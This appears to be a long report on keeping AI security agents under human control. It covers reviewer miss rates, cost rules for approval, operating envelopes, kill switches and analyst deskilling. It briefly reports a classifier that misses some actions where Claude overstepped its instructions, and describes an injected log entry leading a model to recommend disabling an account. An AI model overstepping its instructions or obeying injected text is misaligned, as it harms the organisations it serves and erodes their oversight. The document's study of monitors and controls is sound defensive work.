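In earlier tests, Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, or two or three an hour at a rate of 600 actions an hour. But it let through 17% of the actions in which Claude had really overstepped its instructions, an estimate that rests on only 52 cases, all from programming. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic warns that the classifier shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

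### Second opinions that are really independent

Second reviewers, like second checks on a detector's alarms, add little if they make the same mistakes as the first. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts a formula from the study of software faults:

errors that escape = machine's error rate × reviewer's miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the cases that mislead the machine also tend to mislead the reviewer. Suppose a machine makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, 50 of them in 900 easy cases and 50 in 100 hard ones. If the reviewer misses 10% of the mistakes in the easy cases and 80% in the hard ones, the reviewer misses 45 in total. The reviewer's average miss rate across all 1,000 cases is 17%, so anyone who assumed that the machine's mistakes and the reviewer's misses were independent would have expected only 17 missed mistakes.

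In Anthropic's experiment, too, testers were less likely to catch the commands that the classifier missed. The classifier missed 116 of the planted commands. Testers would have caught about 16 of these if they had been as likely to refuse them as any others, but they caught six. Adding the human check to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. More careful reviewers could have raised it much further.

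The testers hadn't seen the classifier's verdicts, so they presumably missed these commands because the commands were harder to recognise. Ghanem argues that showing people the machine's verdict before they form a view also makes their judgement depend on it, and Bono's analysts show how large this effect can be.

A company could therefore ask analysts to record their own judgement on some cases before they see the AI's. Doing this for every case would bring back the reviewer's dilemma, since people would be redoing the machine's work, but a team could do it for critical servers and a random sample of the rest. Ghanem notes that different AI models or fixed analytical tools can also restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. For the file server, a simple program that checks the change calendar may give a better second opinion than another language model that reads the same logs.

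### Planted errors

Teams can test how well their reviewers catch mistakes by planting errors, much as Anthropic did. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends inserting wrong proposals among the real ones and blocking the wrong ones before they take effect. It also suggests recording how long reviewers take, how often they reject or edit a proposal, and whether the screen shows them what the proposal would do. If approvals are a formality, the system is more autonomous in practice than the company's policy says.

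A test that plants errors for reviewers to catch also has to include good proposals, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything. It needs a fair number of errors to give a precise result. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, their true catch rate probably lies between 45% and 75%. The planted errors should resemble the ones the system really makes, and reviewers shouldn't be able to recognise them as tests. For example, a good planted error would be a request to isolate a server during an approved migration, as long as the analyst can find the migration in the calendar.

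## How can people set the limits before the machine acts?

Reviewers catch more mistakes when they have fewer requests to judge, so an organisation has to decide in advance which actions should wait for a person's approval. A review is worthwhile if the mistakes it prevents would do more harm than the attack does during the wait.

### When is a review worth the delay?

Suppose software proposes an action to contain an attack. The choice between acting at once and asking a person depends on five quantities:

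- **p** is the chance that the alert is real.
- **C** is the cost of taking the action when there is no attack.
- **D** is the damage the attack would do if nobody stopped it.
- **q** is the share of that damage that happens during the review.
- **r** is the share of wrong actions that the review stops.

If the software acts at once, and prompt action prevents all the damage, the company loses money only when the alert is false. The expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If a person reviews the action first, a real attack does q × D of damage in the meantime, and some wrong actions still get through. The expected cost is then p × q × D + (1 − p) × (1 − r) × C. Review is the cheaper option when

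(1 − p) × r × C > p × q × D

The left side is the damage from mistakes that review would prevent, and the right side is the damage done while everyone waits for the review. The table applies this comparison to two actions, using invented figures. The second action, cancelling every password and access key in the company, has a lower q because the software has already isolated the first infected laptop, which slows the intruder down.

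| | Isolate one laptop | Revoke every credential |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the alert is real (p) | 90% | 90% |
| Damage if nobody acts (D) | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cost of a wrong action (C) | $20,000 | $5 million |
| Share of damage during review (q) | 30% | 5% |
| Share of wrong actions stopped (r) | 80% | 80% |
| Mistakes that review prevents | $1,600 | $400,000 |
| Damage during review | $270,000 | $45,000 |
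| Cheaper choice | Act at once | Ask first |

Large errors in the figures would not change the laptop result, because a wrong isolation would have to cost about $3.4 million before review paid for itself. The result for credentials depends much more on the reviewers. If they stopped only 13.6% of wrong actions, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, review would prevent $68,000 of mistakes, not much more than the $45,000 it costs. The formula leaves out the reviewers' wages and the genuine attacks they wrongly dismiss. With the figures in the table, review would stop being worthwhile if they refused more than about 42% of justified revocations.

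Doing nothing is a third option. For the laptop, it is cheapest when the chance of a real attack is below about 0.6%, asking is cheapest between 0.6% and 5%, and acting at once is cheapest above that. If a detector is wrong in 91% of its isolations, the chance of a real attack is still 9%, so isolating the laptop immediately is cheapest. For the credentials, doing nothing is cheapest below about 51%, asking is cheapest between about 51% and 99%, and acting at once is cheapest only above that.

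This way of choosing is older than AI agents. In 1999, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that chance and the consequences of a wrong guess, the program did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar. *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, by Lee, Fan and colleagues, applied similar reasoning to network attacks. Its scale rates the damage from an intruder who gains full control of a machine at 100 points and the burden of responding at 40 to 60, so a response is worthwhile. For somebody scanning the network, the damage is 2 points and the burden of responding is 5 to 7, so the software should only log the scan.

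Lee and colleagues warned that putting exact figures on every cost usually misleads, and recommended comparing relative sizes instead. That is good advice here too, because a company doesn't need to know whether wrongly isolating a system costs $20,000 or $60,000 if it would make the same decision either way.

To set limits in advance, an organisation needs to know how often people and software are wrong. Sheridan and Parasuraman proposed a test for deciding whether a person or software should detect a failure (*Human versus automation in responding to failures*, 2000). The test requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both. Security companies rarely publish those rates, so the organisation would have to measure them.

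### An envelope for defensive software

Nobody can work through these sums during an attack, so a company has to turn them into standing rules. SecODD, which Kang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, is one of the more detailed attempts. They borrowed the idea from self-driving cars. A car's "operational design domain" is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. The security version is an operating envelope with four dimensions:

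permitted combinations ⊆ assets × times × data × actions

The symbol ⊆ means that the company permits only some of the possible combinations. An agent might be allowed to isolate an office laptop at any hour but a test server only outside maintenance periods. Kang and colleagues give this example of an envelope:

| | The agent may act alone | The agent may not act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Computers outside the live business systems, sandboxed accounts | Access roles in live systems, customer-facing services |
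| Times | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software releases, change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal or low-sensitivity | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Actions | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one computer | Revoke all of an organisation's credentials, change policy across several customers |

The company can also write exceptions in advance. For instance, it might temporarily allow the agent to isolate a live server if there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent check has confirmed that the systems involved are trustworthy.

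Within the envelope, the agent is always in one of four control states:

- **Advisory.** The agent proposes an action and a person decides.
- **Reversible automated.** The agent acts alone, but only if the company can undo the action within a set time.
- **High-impact automated.** The agent takes a serious action that people authorised beforehand and must review afterwards.
- **Halt.** The agent stops, and keeps only the minimum of its permissions.

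Events such as alarms, human overrides and failed updates move the agent from one state to another.

Kang and colleagues also quantify human oversight as the probability that a qualified person could override the agent within a set time. Companies would estimate it from records of how quickly staff responded, whether the override controls were working, and who was on call. Suppose a company stages 40 unannounced drills in which its software isolates a spare computer and a qualified analyst has ten minutes to reverse the isolation. If analysts succeed in 19 of 20 daytime drills and 12 of 20 night drills, the estimates are 95% and 60%. Reporting only the combined figure of 78% would hide the problem at night. With only 20 night drills, the true figure at night could be anywhere between about 39% and 78%.

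By default, SecODD requires 95% of overrides to arrive in time, so this company would narrowly pass during the day and fail at night. The time limit matters as much as the percentage. For a reversible action, the override can come after the software has acted, so the company could base the limit on how long a mistaken isolation takes to do serious harm.

### The renamed files, step by step

Kang and colleagues apply this framework to their scenario in which the agent mistakes a migration for ransomware, cuts off a critical server and freezes its service account.

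1. **Control state.** They place the agent in the reversible automated state. But their own definitions give freezing such an account, on a critical system, as an example of a high-impact action. Under their rules, high-impact actions that affect accounts or customer-facing services need approval from two people. If the freeze counts as high-impact, the agent should fail the test of human involvement, which they mark as passed.
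2. **Envelope.** The action fails here because the company never told the agent about the migration. In the example envelope, an agent without an up-to-date record of planned changes has to fall back to the advisory state.
3. **Evidence.** Investigators look at what each organisation had the authority and the duty to do, and what records it kept. They find that the company didn't connect its change records to the agent. They also find weaknesses in how the supplier tested the agent and how the infrastructure provider delivered logs.
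4. **Recovery.** The scenario assumes that the company had rehearsed the rollback, so it passes.
5. **Remedy.** The agent must ask a person whenever the change record is missing, and must find two independent signs of ransomware before it contains anything. It loses its authority to act alone if it keeps making this mistake on the same kind of critical machine.

Requiring two signs is sensible, because renamed files and unreadable files together are much better evidence than either alone. The fallback to asking is harder to judge, because if the alert is real, the ransomware keeps encrypting while the analyst wakes up. Suppose wrongly isolating this server costs $500,000 and the other figures are the same as for the laptop. Asking is then better than acting at once only if the chance of a real attack is below about 57%. A missing change record might well bring the chance that low in a company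 that often moves data at night, but if the company never does, the fallback would mostly help the attacker.

After an incident, SecODD scores how much accountability falls on the company that deployed the agent:

L = α × (1 if the action was outside the envelope, otherwise 0) + β × (1 − override probability) + γ × (1 if the company broke the evidence conditions, otherwise 0)

Policymakers choose the weights α, β and γ. If all three are 1, the night-time isolation scores 1 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.4. The same mistake would score 1.05 by day, or 0.4 at night if the action had been inside the envelope. Kang and colleagues intend the score to organise an investigation, not to set damages.

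Even so, the score leaves out the size of the harm, so cutting off one laptop for ten minutes can score as high as disconnecting a hospital. The score also covers only actions the agent took. If an agent waited for approval while ransomware destroyed a company's files, there would be no action to score. A company that wanted low scores would have a reason to keep its agent waiting even when speed mattered.

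The last term depends on seven conditions, which Kang and colleagues call a "mitigation safe harbor". They propose only that meeting the conditions should count as evidence of due care, not that it should give legal immunity.

1. **Declared limits.** The company keeps a dated version of the envelope and a list of forbidden actions.
2. **Human review.** People authorise high-impact actions beforehand and can review them in time.
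3. **Independent evaluation.** Testers simulate attacks and run the agent in "shadow mode", in which it proposes actions without carrying them out.
4. **Tamper-evident logs.** The records cover inputs, model versions, commands and overrides, and the agent can't rewrite them.
5. **Updates.** The company installs safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
6. **Working overrides.** Staff rehearse overrides and rollback on a published schedule, with more than one way to override the agent.
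7. **Incident reports.** The company reports to an official registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

Shadow mode is especially useful because it lets a company count the agent's mistakes before they can hurt anybody. But the condition on updates could cause trouble, because a short deadline leaves little time to test whether an update has changed how the agent behaves.

Kang and colleagues tested SecODD only on hypothetical scenarios. In the other scenario, a server's clock drifts during maintenance, so employees' time-based login codes stop working. The agent mistakes the failed logins for an attack and revokes everyone's credentials. Applying SecODD identifies what went wrong in both cases, but the researchers invented the facts, including which tests each company had passed. Trials in working security centres are needed to show whether the framework prevents such failures, and how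 many attacks get through because of it.

### Different limits for different actions

Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, from July 2026, starts from the action instead of the agent. It uses five levels of autonomy. At level 0 a person does the work, and at level 1 the machine only advises. Level 2 requires approval for each action. At level 3 the machine acts within limits that people have set, while someone can veto or stop it, and at level 4 it acts without supervision. Five criteria determine the highest level an action may have:

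- **Consequence:** how much harm a wrong action would do.
- **Reversibility:** how quickly someone can undo it. Ghanem considers this the most important criterion.
- **Time-criticality:** whether the decision has to come sooner than a competent person could review it.
- **Verifiability:** whether something independent of the AI model can check the result.
- **Adversarial exposure:** whether an attacker can influence the information behind the action.

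An action qualifies for level 4 only if it does well on consequence, reversibility, verifiability and exposure. Urgent actions can have level 3 if they are easy to undo or to check independently. Serious or irreversible actions need approval when there is time for it. People always make some decisions, including whether to change the limits, retrain a model or switch off a safeguard.

The two frameworks often agree, but they treat live servers differently.

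| Action | Kang and colleagues | Ghanem |
|---|---|---|
| Rank alerts | Advisory state | Level 4 |
| Isolate an ordinary computer | Automatic if reversible in time | Level 3 if staff have tested automatic restoration |
| Isolate a live, customer-facing server | Two people approve, unless a prepared exception applies | Level 3 if staff have tested automatic restoration, otherwise level 2 |
| Revoke everyone's credentials | Forbidden to the agent by default | Level 2 under the general rule, if there is time for review |
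| Change the limits | The deploying company decides | Always a human decision |

Ghanem's rule seems better suited to fast ransomware on a live server, because getting approval from two people at night could take most of an hour. But a company that uses his rule should treat a server as easy to restore only if its customers can tolerate the interruption.

Ranking alerts at level 4 is questionable by his own criteria. He allows it because ranking changes nothing on the network, but attackers can write some of the text the ranking depends on. People may also never see an alert at the bottom of a long list, so ranking it there can have much the same effect as closing it.

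Ghanem's rules are strict about urgent, irreversible actions. If an action can't wait for approval and doesn't fit the limits, the machine may not take it. Suppose ransomware is running on a server that nobody can disconnect, and the only way to stop it is to cut the power, which destroys evidence. If the machine waits, the ransomware might destroy the only copy of the company's files. The rule preserves the evidence but puts the files at risk, whereas the cost calculation would probably favour cutting the power. A company could authorise cutting the power in advance, but only if someone had foreseen the situation.

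### Who enforces the limits?

A written limit is of little use if the agent can ignore it or an attacker can persuade the agent to break it. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* (2026), a design proposal by one of the company's employees, therefore keeps authorisation outside the language model. The model gathers evidence and recommends a response, and a separate program with fixed rules checks whether that response is on the approved list. If an intruder hides the instruction "disable this account" in a log entry and the model recommends doing so, the program can still block it. Google uses fixed playbooks for containment, which have a similar effect.

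This protection does not stop an intruder who asks for something on the list. If the software may isolate any laptop, a misled model can isolate the wrong one. The separate program needs to check some facts independently, such as who owns the machine and whether anyone has planned work on it.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's standing authority from permission for a particular action. In its example, an agent may place orders up to a certain value. An $8,000 order is within the limit, but the system holds it because a required compliance check hasn't happened yet. Similarly, an agent could have standing authority to isolate servers but still have to pass a check of the change calendar each time.

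*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends letting a defensive agent contain a threat quickly and temporarily, but requiring an operator's confirmation before it changes any policy permanently. People also have to write the policy and revise it as conditions change, because limits that the agent could edit would not constrain it in practice.

### Making mistakes smaller and easier to undo

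*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an AI agent for a security operations centre that must write a reversal script for every action it proposes. An analyst can run the script with one click. Before acting, the system also tries the action on a simulated copy of the network to avoid mistakes such as quarantining the only working DNS server, which other machines use to find addresses. On its own, the agent may take only reversible actions. The design counts ending a user's session as reversible, but although the user can log in again, they may lose unsaved work.

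A script that nobody has run may fail when it is needed. SecODD therefore requires companies to time their rehearsals, and suspends the agent's authority if a rollback fails or takes too long.

**Rate limits.** A cap on how many actions the software may take per minute limits how far a mistake can spread:

wrong actions before someone steps in = actions per minute × minutes until someone stops the software

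If a faulty detector isolates 100 computers a minute and the analyst takes 20 minutes to log in, 2,000 computers go offline. With a cap of one a minute, only 20 do. But the cap also slows the response to a real attack. If an intruder compromises 20 computers at once, the last of them stays connected for about 20 minutes. A company could let the software isolate ten computers immediately and require a person's approval for more, which would handle many small attacks without letting the software disconnect a whole office.

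In a staged release, software makers can send a patch or new detection rule to a small group of machines first, and stop if those machines fail. Ghanem would let an AI system deploy its own patches this way, provided fixed tests check them and the rollback is automatic. The size of the first group matters, because one per cent of the eight million computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage would still have been 80,000. Each stage also has to last long enough for failures to appear, and during that time the remaining machines lack the new protection.

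A block that expires automatically limits the harm from a mistake nobody has noticed. Ghanem uses such a block as his example of an action that software can take within preset limits. But ransomware that stops when the software freezes its account may resume when the freeze ends. If the analyst is still asleep after thirty minutes, the software should be able to renew the freeze on new evidence, perhaps twice, before waking somebody more senior.

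### Halt switches and circuit breakers

People also need a way to stop the agent when its limits turn out to be wrong. SecODD requires at least two independent ways to stop it, so that one broken control panel can't leave it running. Ghanem wants the stop switch to be outside the AI system and everything it depends on, because an attacker who has corrupted the model may also have corrupted checks that use the same model. A simple program could stop the agent, as long as a person chose the program's thresholds and is responsible for them.

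OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping the company's own research models. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models' output if Control Room itself goes down. It is part of the safeguards that OpenAI set out in November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

Thirty-five seconds is very fast for a person to halt an agent, but an agent that issues a command every 2.4 seconds would issue about 14 more in that time. The 35 seconds are also counted from when somebody decides to intervene, which may be long after the first mistake. Halting the agent doesn't reconnect the servers it has already isolated.

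Stopping everything when the switch fails makes sense for research models, but it could be dangerous for network defence because an attacker who disabled the switch would also disable the defence. A safer design might leave existing blocks in place, let simple fixed rules keep running, and take away only the agent's power to start anything new.

Stock markets provide a precedent for automatic halts. US exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20%, trading stops for the day. Trading paused this way four times in March 2020. Nobody has to decide during the panic whether the fall is serious enough to halt trading, and traders get time to check what has happened.

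A security team could similarly have its software pause after isolating 5% of the company's computers in an hour. Unlike a market halt, which stops everyone, a pause in the defence doesn't stop the attacker. Known thresholds can also change people's behaviour. China introduced market circuit breakers in January 2016 and suspended them within days, after critics complained that they encouraged investors to sell before trading stopped. An attacker who knew about the 5% limit might provoke enough false alarms to reach it, then begin the real attack.

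Restarting can also be risky. OpenAI (2026) reported that a protective circuit breaker had paused part of the system that assigns computing capacity to its models, while other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the circuit breaker was released on March 4, all the changes ran at once and took down many of the machines serving the models. Errors and delays lasted about 30 minutes. A defensive agent that resumed its old plans after a two-hour pause could isolate dozens of computers that staff had already cleaned, so it should discard those plans and check the network again before acting.

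### Where limits fail

Limits have gaps because the people who write them can't foresee every case, such as a migration that starts a day early. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* classes each action as permitted, prohibited or unspecified, and these gaps fall under unspecified. Sending every unspecified case to a person is cautious, but it brings back the original problem when nobody is awake. Replaying old incidents in shadow mode would reveal some of the gaps beforehand, though not those that a new kind of attack would open.

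Attackers can also stay just below a threshold. If the software reacts when an account renames more than 500 files in a minute, ransomware that renames 499 a minute can encrypt almost 240,000 in an eight-hour night. A daily total would catch it, and so would checking whether the files still open. Lee and colleagues describe slow scans, which attackers spread over a long period to avoid detection in the same way. They estimate that comparing a connection with many earlier ones might take 100 times as much computing as examining its first packet of data. Computing is much cheaper now, but companies still have to store the records and decide how far back to look.

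Small actions can add up even when each is within the limits. Suppose the software may isolate any ordinary computer for thirty minutes, and a hospital ward has 20 of them. Isolating one is a nuisance, but isolating all 20 cuts the ward off from patient records. Similarly, isolating one computer 16 times in a row stops its user from working on it for a whole eight-hour shift. The cost of a wrong action in the opening calculation therefore has to account for what the software has already done. The first isolation in the ward might cost $500 and the last one $50,000. A limit on isolations per ward would deal with this example, but somebody has to know which computers belong together. Kang and colleagues list the lack of a cap on total damage among the failures in their lockout scenario.

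Organisations will also feel pressure to widen the limits. Approvals are slow, the software is usually right, and every attack that succeeds while the agent waits for permission strengthens the case for letting it act. *Assume autonomy*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, recommends starting with narrow permissions and expanding them as the system earns confidence. That is reasonable, but a good record may not reveal rare, disastrous mistakes. If an agent has taken 300 actions without a mistake, a company can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. But an agent that makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 actions on average would still have a 97% chance of completing 300 without one.

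Ghanem accepts that organisations will handle larger volumes by widening the limits, and prefers this to having people approve more actions with less care. He hypothesises that checking a sample of the agent's actions afterwards would catch more errors than approving every action in a hurry, but he hasn't tested this. He would also record who made each change to the limits. An organisation could also give every new permission an end date, so that it expires unless someone argues for keeping it.

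## What would security professionals do, and would they keep the skill to step in?

If AI systems handled most attacks, security staff would spend more of their time writing, testing and revising the limits on automated defence. They would also check samples of the systems' decisions, deal with unusual cases, protect the systems themselves, and negotiate with other departments over what the systems may interrupt. Most of this extends work that security managers already do.

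| Task | Old part | New part |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing limits | Firewall rules, access permissions, change approval | Anticipating what an agent that chooses its own steps might do, and retesting after model updates |
| Checking samples | Rereading some of the tickets that analysts have closed | Estimating the error rate of a system that makes thousands of decisions a day |
| Handling exceptions | Taking over hard cases from junior staff | Judging a finished analysis that may be wrong |
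| Securing the agents | Managing accounts, passwords and permissions | Guarding against prompt injection |
| Bargaining | Agreeing when a system may go offline for patching | Agreeing beforehand what software may cut off without asking |

Securing AI agents begins with the same kind of inventory that companies have long needed for their servers and user accounts. In SiliconANGLE's *agentic AI security requires human oversight* (2026), the industry analyst Jon Oltsik says organisations have to find out which agents they have and what those agents access before they can govern them.

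Chismon's "political" problems mostly involve a security team that wants to change something and colleagues who resist. With AI agents, the security analysts may be the reluctant ones. Help Net Security's *AI is changing cybersecurity roles, and entry-level jobs are at risk* cites research by the security company Exabeam in which 38% of executives were comfortable letting AI act on its own, but only 10% of analysts trusted it to.

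### One night shift, before and after

Junior analysts have usually learned by repetition. *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder to get* (Zorz, 2026) describes them working through the same phishing email dozens of times and investigating familiar malware until they know what normal activity looks like. The table shows two imagined night shifts, one worked by an analyst of this kind and the other by an analyst who supervises AI agents.

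| Time | Analyst who handles alerts | Analyst who supervises agents |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | Opens a queue of 60 alerts | Reads which limits and models changed during the day |
| 22:30 | Checks reported emails, most from one phishing campaign | Judges ten closed alerts without seeing the agent's verdicts, then compares |
| 01:00 | Traces a common piece of malware on a laptop | Investigates a case in which two agents disagree |
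| 03:00 | Sees files being renamed, phones the engineer and learns that a migration started early | Sees that software has frozen an account, phones the engineer and lifts the freeze |
| 04:00 | Returns to the phishing emails | Adds the migration to the test cases and drafts a change to the rule |
| 05:30 | Writes up the night's cases | Explains the freeze to the manager whose job it interrupted |

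Both analysts make the same phone call at 3 a.m., but with different experience. Over 200 shifts, the analyst with the queue investigates 12,000 alerts, or 60 a night, while the supervisor looks closely at 2,400 cases, or 12 a night. Those cases are harder, so the supervisor may learn more from each, but sees much less of the ordinary activity that makes an attack stand out.

Some companies say they already work much like the right-hand column. Arctic Wolf, which sells network monitoring, claims that AI agents resolve 60% of its customers' investigations without a person and that people handle only 2% alone (Information Age, *AI is killing off entry-level cybersecurity jobs*, 2026). The change is less complete elsewhere. ISC2 (2026), a membership body for security professionals, surveyed 856 of them who use AI at work. Over the past year, 63% had spent more time reviewing AI output, but 32%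 were also doing more hands-on work, while 35% were doing less. For many people, checking the AI seems to come on top of their old work.

### What is happening to security jobs?

US employers are advertising fewer security jobs, though it isn't clear that AI is the reason. *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), by the recruitment firm CyberSN, counts 235,786 postings in the first nine months of the year, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025. But 2025 was an unusually strong year, and the fall from 2024 is only about 4%. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reports that postings for chief information security officers fell by 38.9%. If AI were mainly replacing beginners, leadership postings would probably have fallen less.

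The mix of jobs has changed more clearly. CyberSN's shares of postings by function imply that postings for defensive roles have fallen by about 24% since 2023. Postings in governance, risk and compliance, where staff write policies and check that the company follows them, have risen by about 36%. New regulation could explain much of this apparent shift from defending to managing. In SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), a summary of a survey of 947 people, 95% of organisations said that regulation affected their hiring, up from 40% a year earlier.

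For beginners, the evidence is mixed:

- **Job postings.** Entry-level jobs make up 9.5% of CyberSN's postings, but only 7.3% in defence against 24.1% in governance, risk and compliance. By these shares, governance advertised more entry-level jobs than defence did, although defence is almost three times as large. A beginner who starts in governance may never work through a queue of alerts. CyberSN gives no earlier figures for these shares, so they don't show whether AI has changed them.
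- **Seniority.** SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) covers job postings in the G7 countries, where senior-titled roles grew by 65% and junior ones by 5.9%. Junior hiring was therefore still growing, but much more slowly.
- **Job cuts.** Information Age reports a survey by Barracuda, a security vendor, in which 45% of 200 Australian respondents linked AI to cuts in entry-level jobs and 33% to cuts in senior ones. Across all 16 countries in the survey, the cuts fell about equally on both.

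In SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), the full report on the survey of 947 people, only 16% of organisations reported cutting headcount because of AI, or 18% according to the report's chart. The report is often cited for the claim that AI is removing analysts' jobs. Among organisations reporting changes, 32% named SOC and security analysts, more than any other role. The text calls these changes "reductions", but the chart with the same figures describes roles where AI is changing the mix of tasks, which is a much weaker claim. Ordinary budget pressure was already common before this year. Of the 16,029 professionals ISC2 (2025) surveyed, 36% reported budget cuts and 24% reported layoffs.

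SANS itself calls the disruption of junior careers a hypothesis. Its chief executive, James Lyne, warned that if too few people learn the basics now, "we won't have seniors and experts later". SANS sells security training, so the warning suits its business, but employers' incentives make it plausible. A company that trains a beginner may lose them to a competitor, so each company does better by hiring people trained elsewhere. Only 4% of organisations found entry-level posts the hardest to fill, while 27% named experts with at least 15 years' experience.

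Forecasts predict much larger changes than these figures show. In *Security Predictions 2026*, written for the security vendor Splunk, Yang expects software to take over the beginners' tier of work and new analysts to start one tier higher. Kirsty Paine, also of Splunk, suggests a new "Tier 4" for people who manage agents. Zorz describes a survey of 500 SOC staff by the vendor Swimlane, in which nearly half expected entry-level jobs to become harder to get. These predictions come from people who sell or already use AI, and nobody has yet shown that analysts who skip the beginners' tier can become as good as those who start there.

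### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why skipping the routine work could be dangerous. Her short paper *Ironies of Automation* was about industrial plants and aircraft, where people watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. It makes four connected points:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which tend to be the hardest.
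2. People have to take over when conditions are abnormal, so they need more skill than usual. But skill fades without use, and people learn to handle new problems by practising on ordinary ones and seeing the results.
3. The first people to supervise an automated plant may cope well because they used to run it by hand. Their successors will never have done so.
4. A very reliable system may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

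The third point makes early success misleading. A security centre that introduces agents this year has analysts who have investigated thousands of alerts, and they may supervise the agents very well. Their success is weak evidence of how the centre will do in ten years, when those analysts have left.

Bainbridge's argument covers two risks, that experienced people may lose a skill and that beginners may never acquire it. Most research on AI measures skill loss among experienced people, but in security the risk to beginners may be greater.

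### Have people lost skills to AI?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Late in 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

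Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study was observational and compared two periods instead of randomly giving some doctors AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, other trends over time and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

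Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that AI might not be the only cause. Workload is another possible cause, because busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study includes 795 examinations from before the change and 1,382 from after it, counting those with and without AI, even though the researchers left out the first 100 at each centre.

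The speed of the fall is puzzling too. These doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and it seems unlikely that within three months they forgot how to recognise a growth. They may have become less attentive, which could be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

A newer study found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. It measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

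| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between before and after using AI in either group. The beginners had improved with AI but didn't clearly keep the improvement. The study is reassuring but can't rule out a moderate loss, because experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp could have fallen by up to 24%. Some beginners also did very few examinations in the last phase.

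Learning with AI may even help trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in their later colonoscopies, but the study covered only six endoscopists.

Research on pilots suggests that some skills last better than others. In a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. An analyst might similarly remember how to isolate a server but struggle to work out which servers an intruder has reached.

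The Swimlane survey recorded security staff's opinions and did not test their skills. About a quarter of respondents said AI had held back their ability to build skills. They were about as satisfied with their jobs as those who said AI had helped them learn (91% against 92%), so managers can't detect the problem by asking about job satisfaction. More than nine in ten respondents were confident that they could catch a wrong recommendation, but in Bono's trial, analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails that the AI had wrongly cleared.

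### Keeping in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or having them practise on simulators if that wasn't possible. A security team could turn off the AI's advice for one analyst at a time and leave containment running. If each analyst did this for an hour of an eight-hour shift, a team of eight would in effect lose one analyst. SANS found that 60% of organisations already name workload as their greatest barrier to training, so busy managers may cancel these drills first.

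Beginners could learn from closed cases. They would investigate the original records without seeing the AI's verdict, then compare their findings with what experienced staff had established. This could teach some things faster than live work. If one alert in 1,000 is a real attack, an analyst who investigates 12,000 alerts a year sees about 12 attacks. A set of 60 closed cases could include the same number. But trainees who see an attack in every fifth case may come to expect attacks too often, so the course also needs long runs of harmless alerts. Instructors should check the answers independently so that trainees don't learn to repeat the AI's mistakes.

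People can't learn from old cases how to decide under pressure or persuade a manager to take a server offline. Staged attacks on a copy of the network would be better practice, and Yang expects agents that simulate attackers to make such exercises routine. SANS recommends mentoring and job rotation. With rotation, people who write the agents' limits could return to investigating cases for a few weeks a year, and analysts could spend time with the teams whose systems they may have to interrupt.

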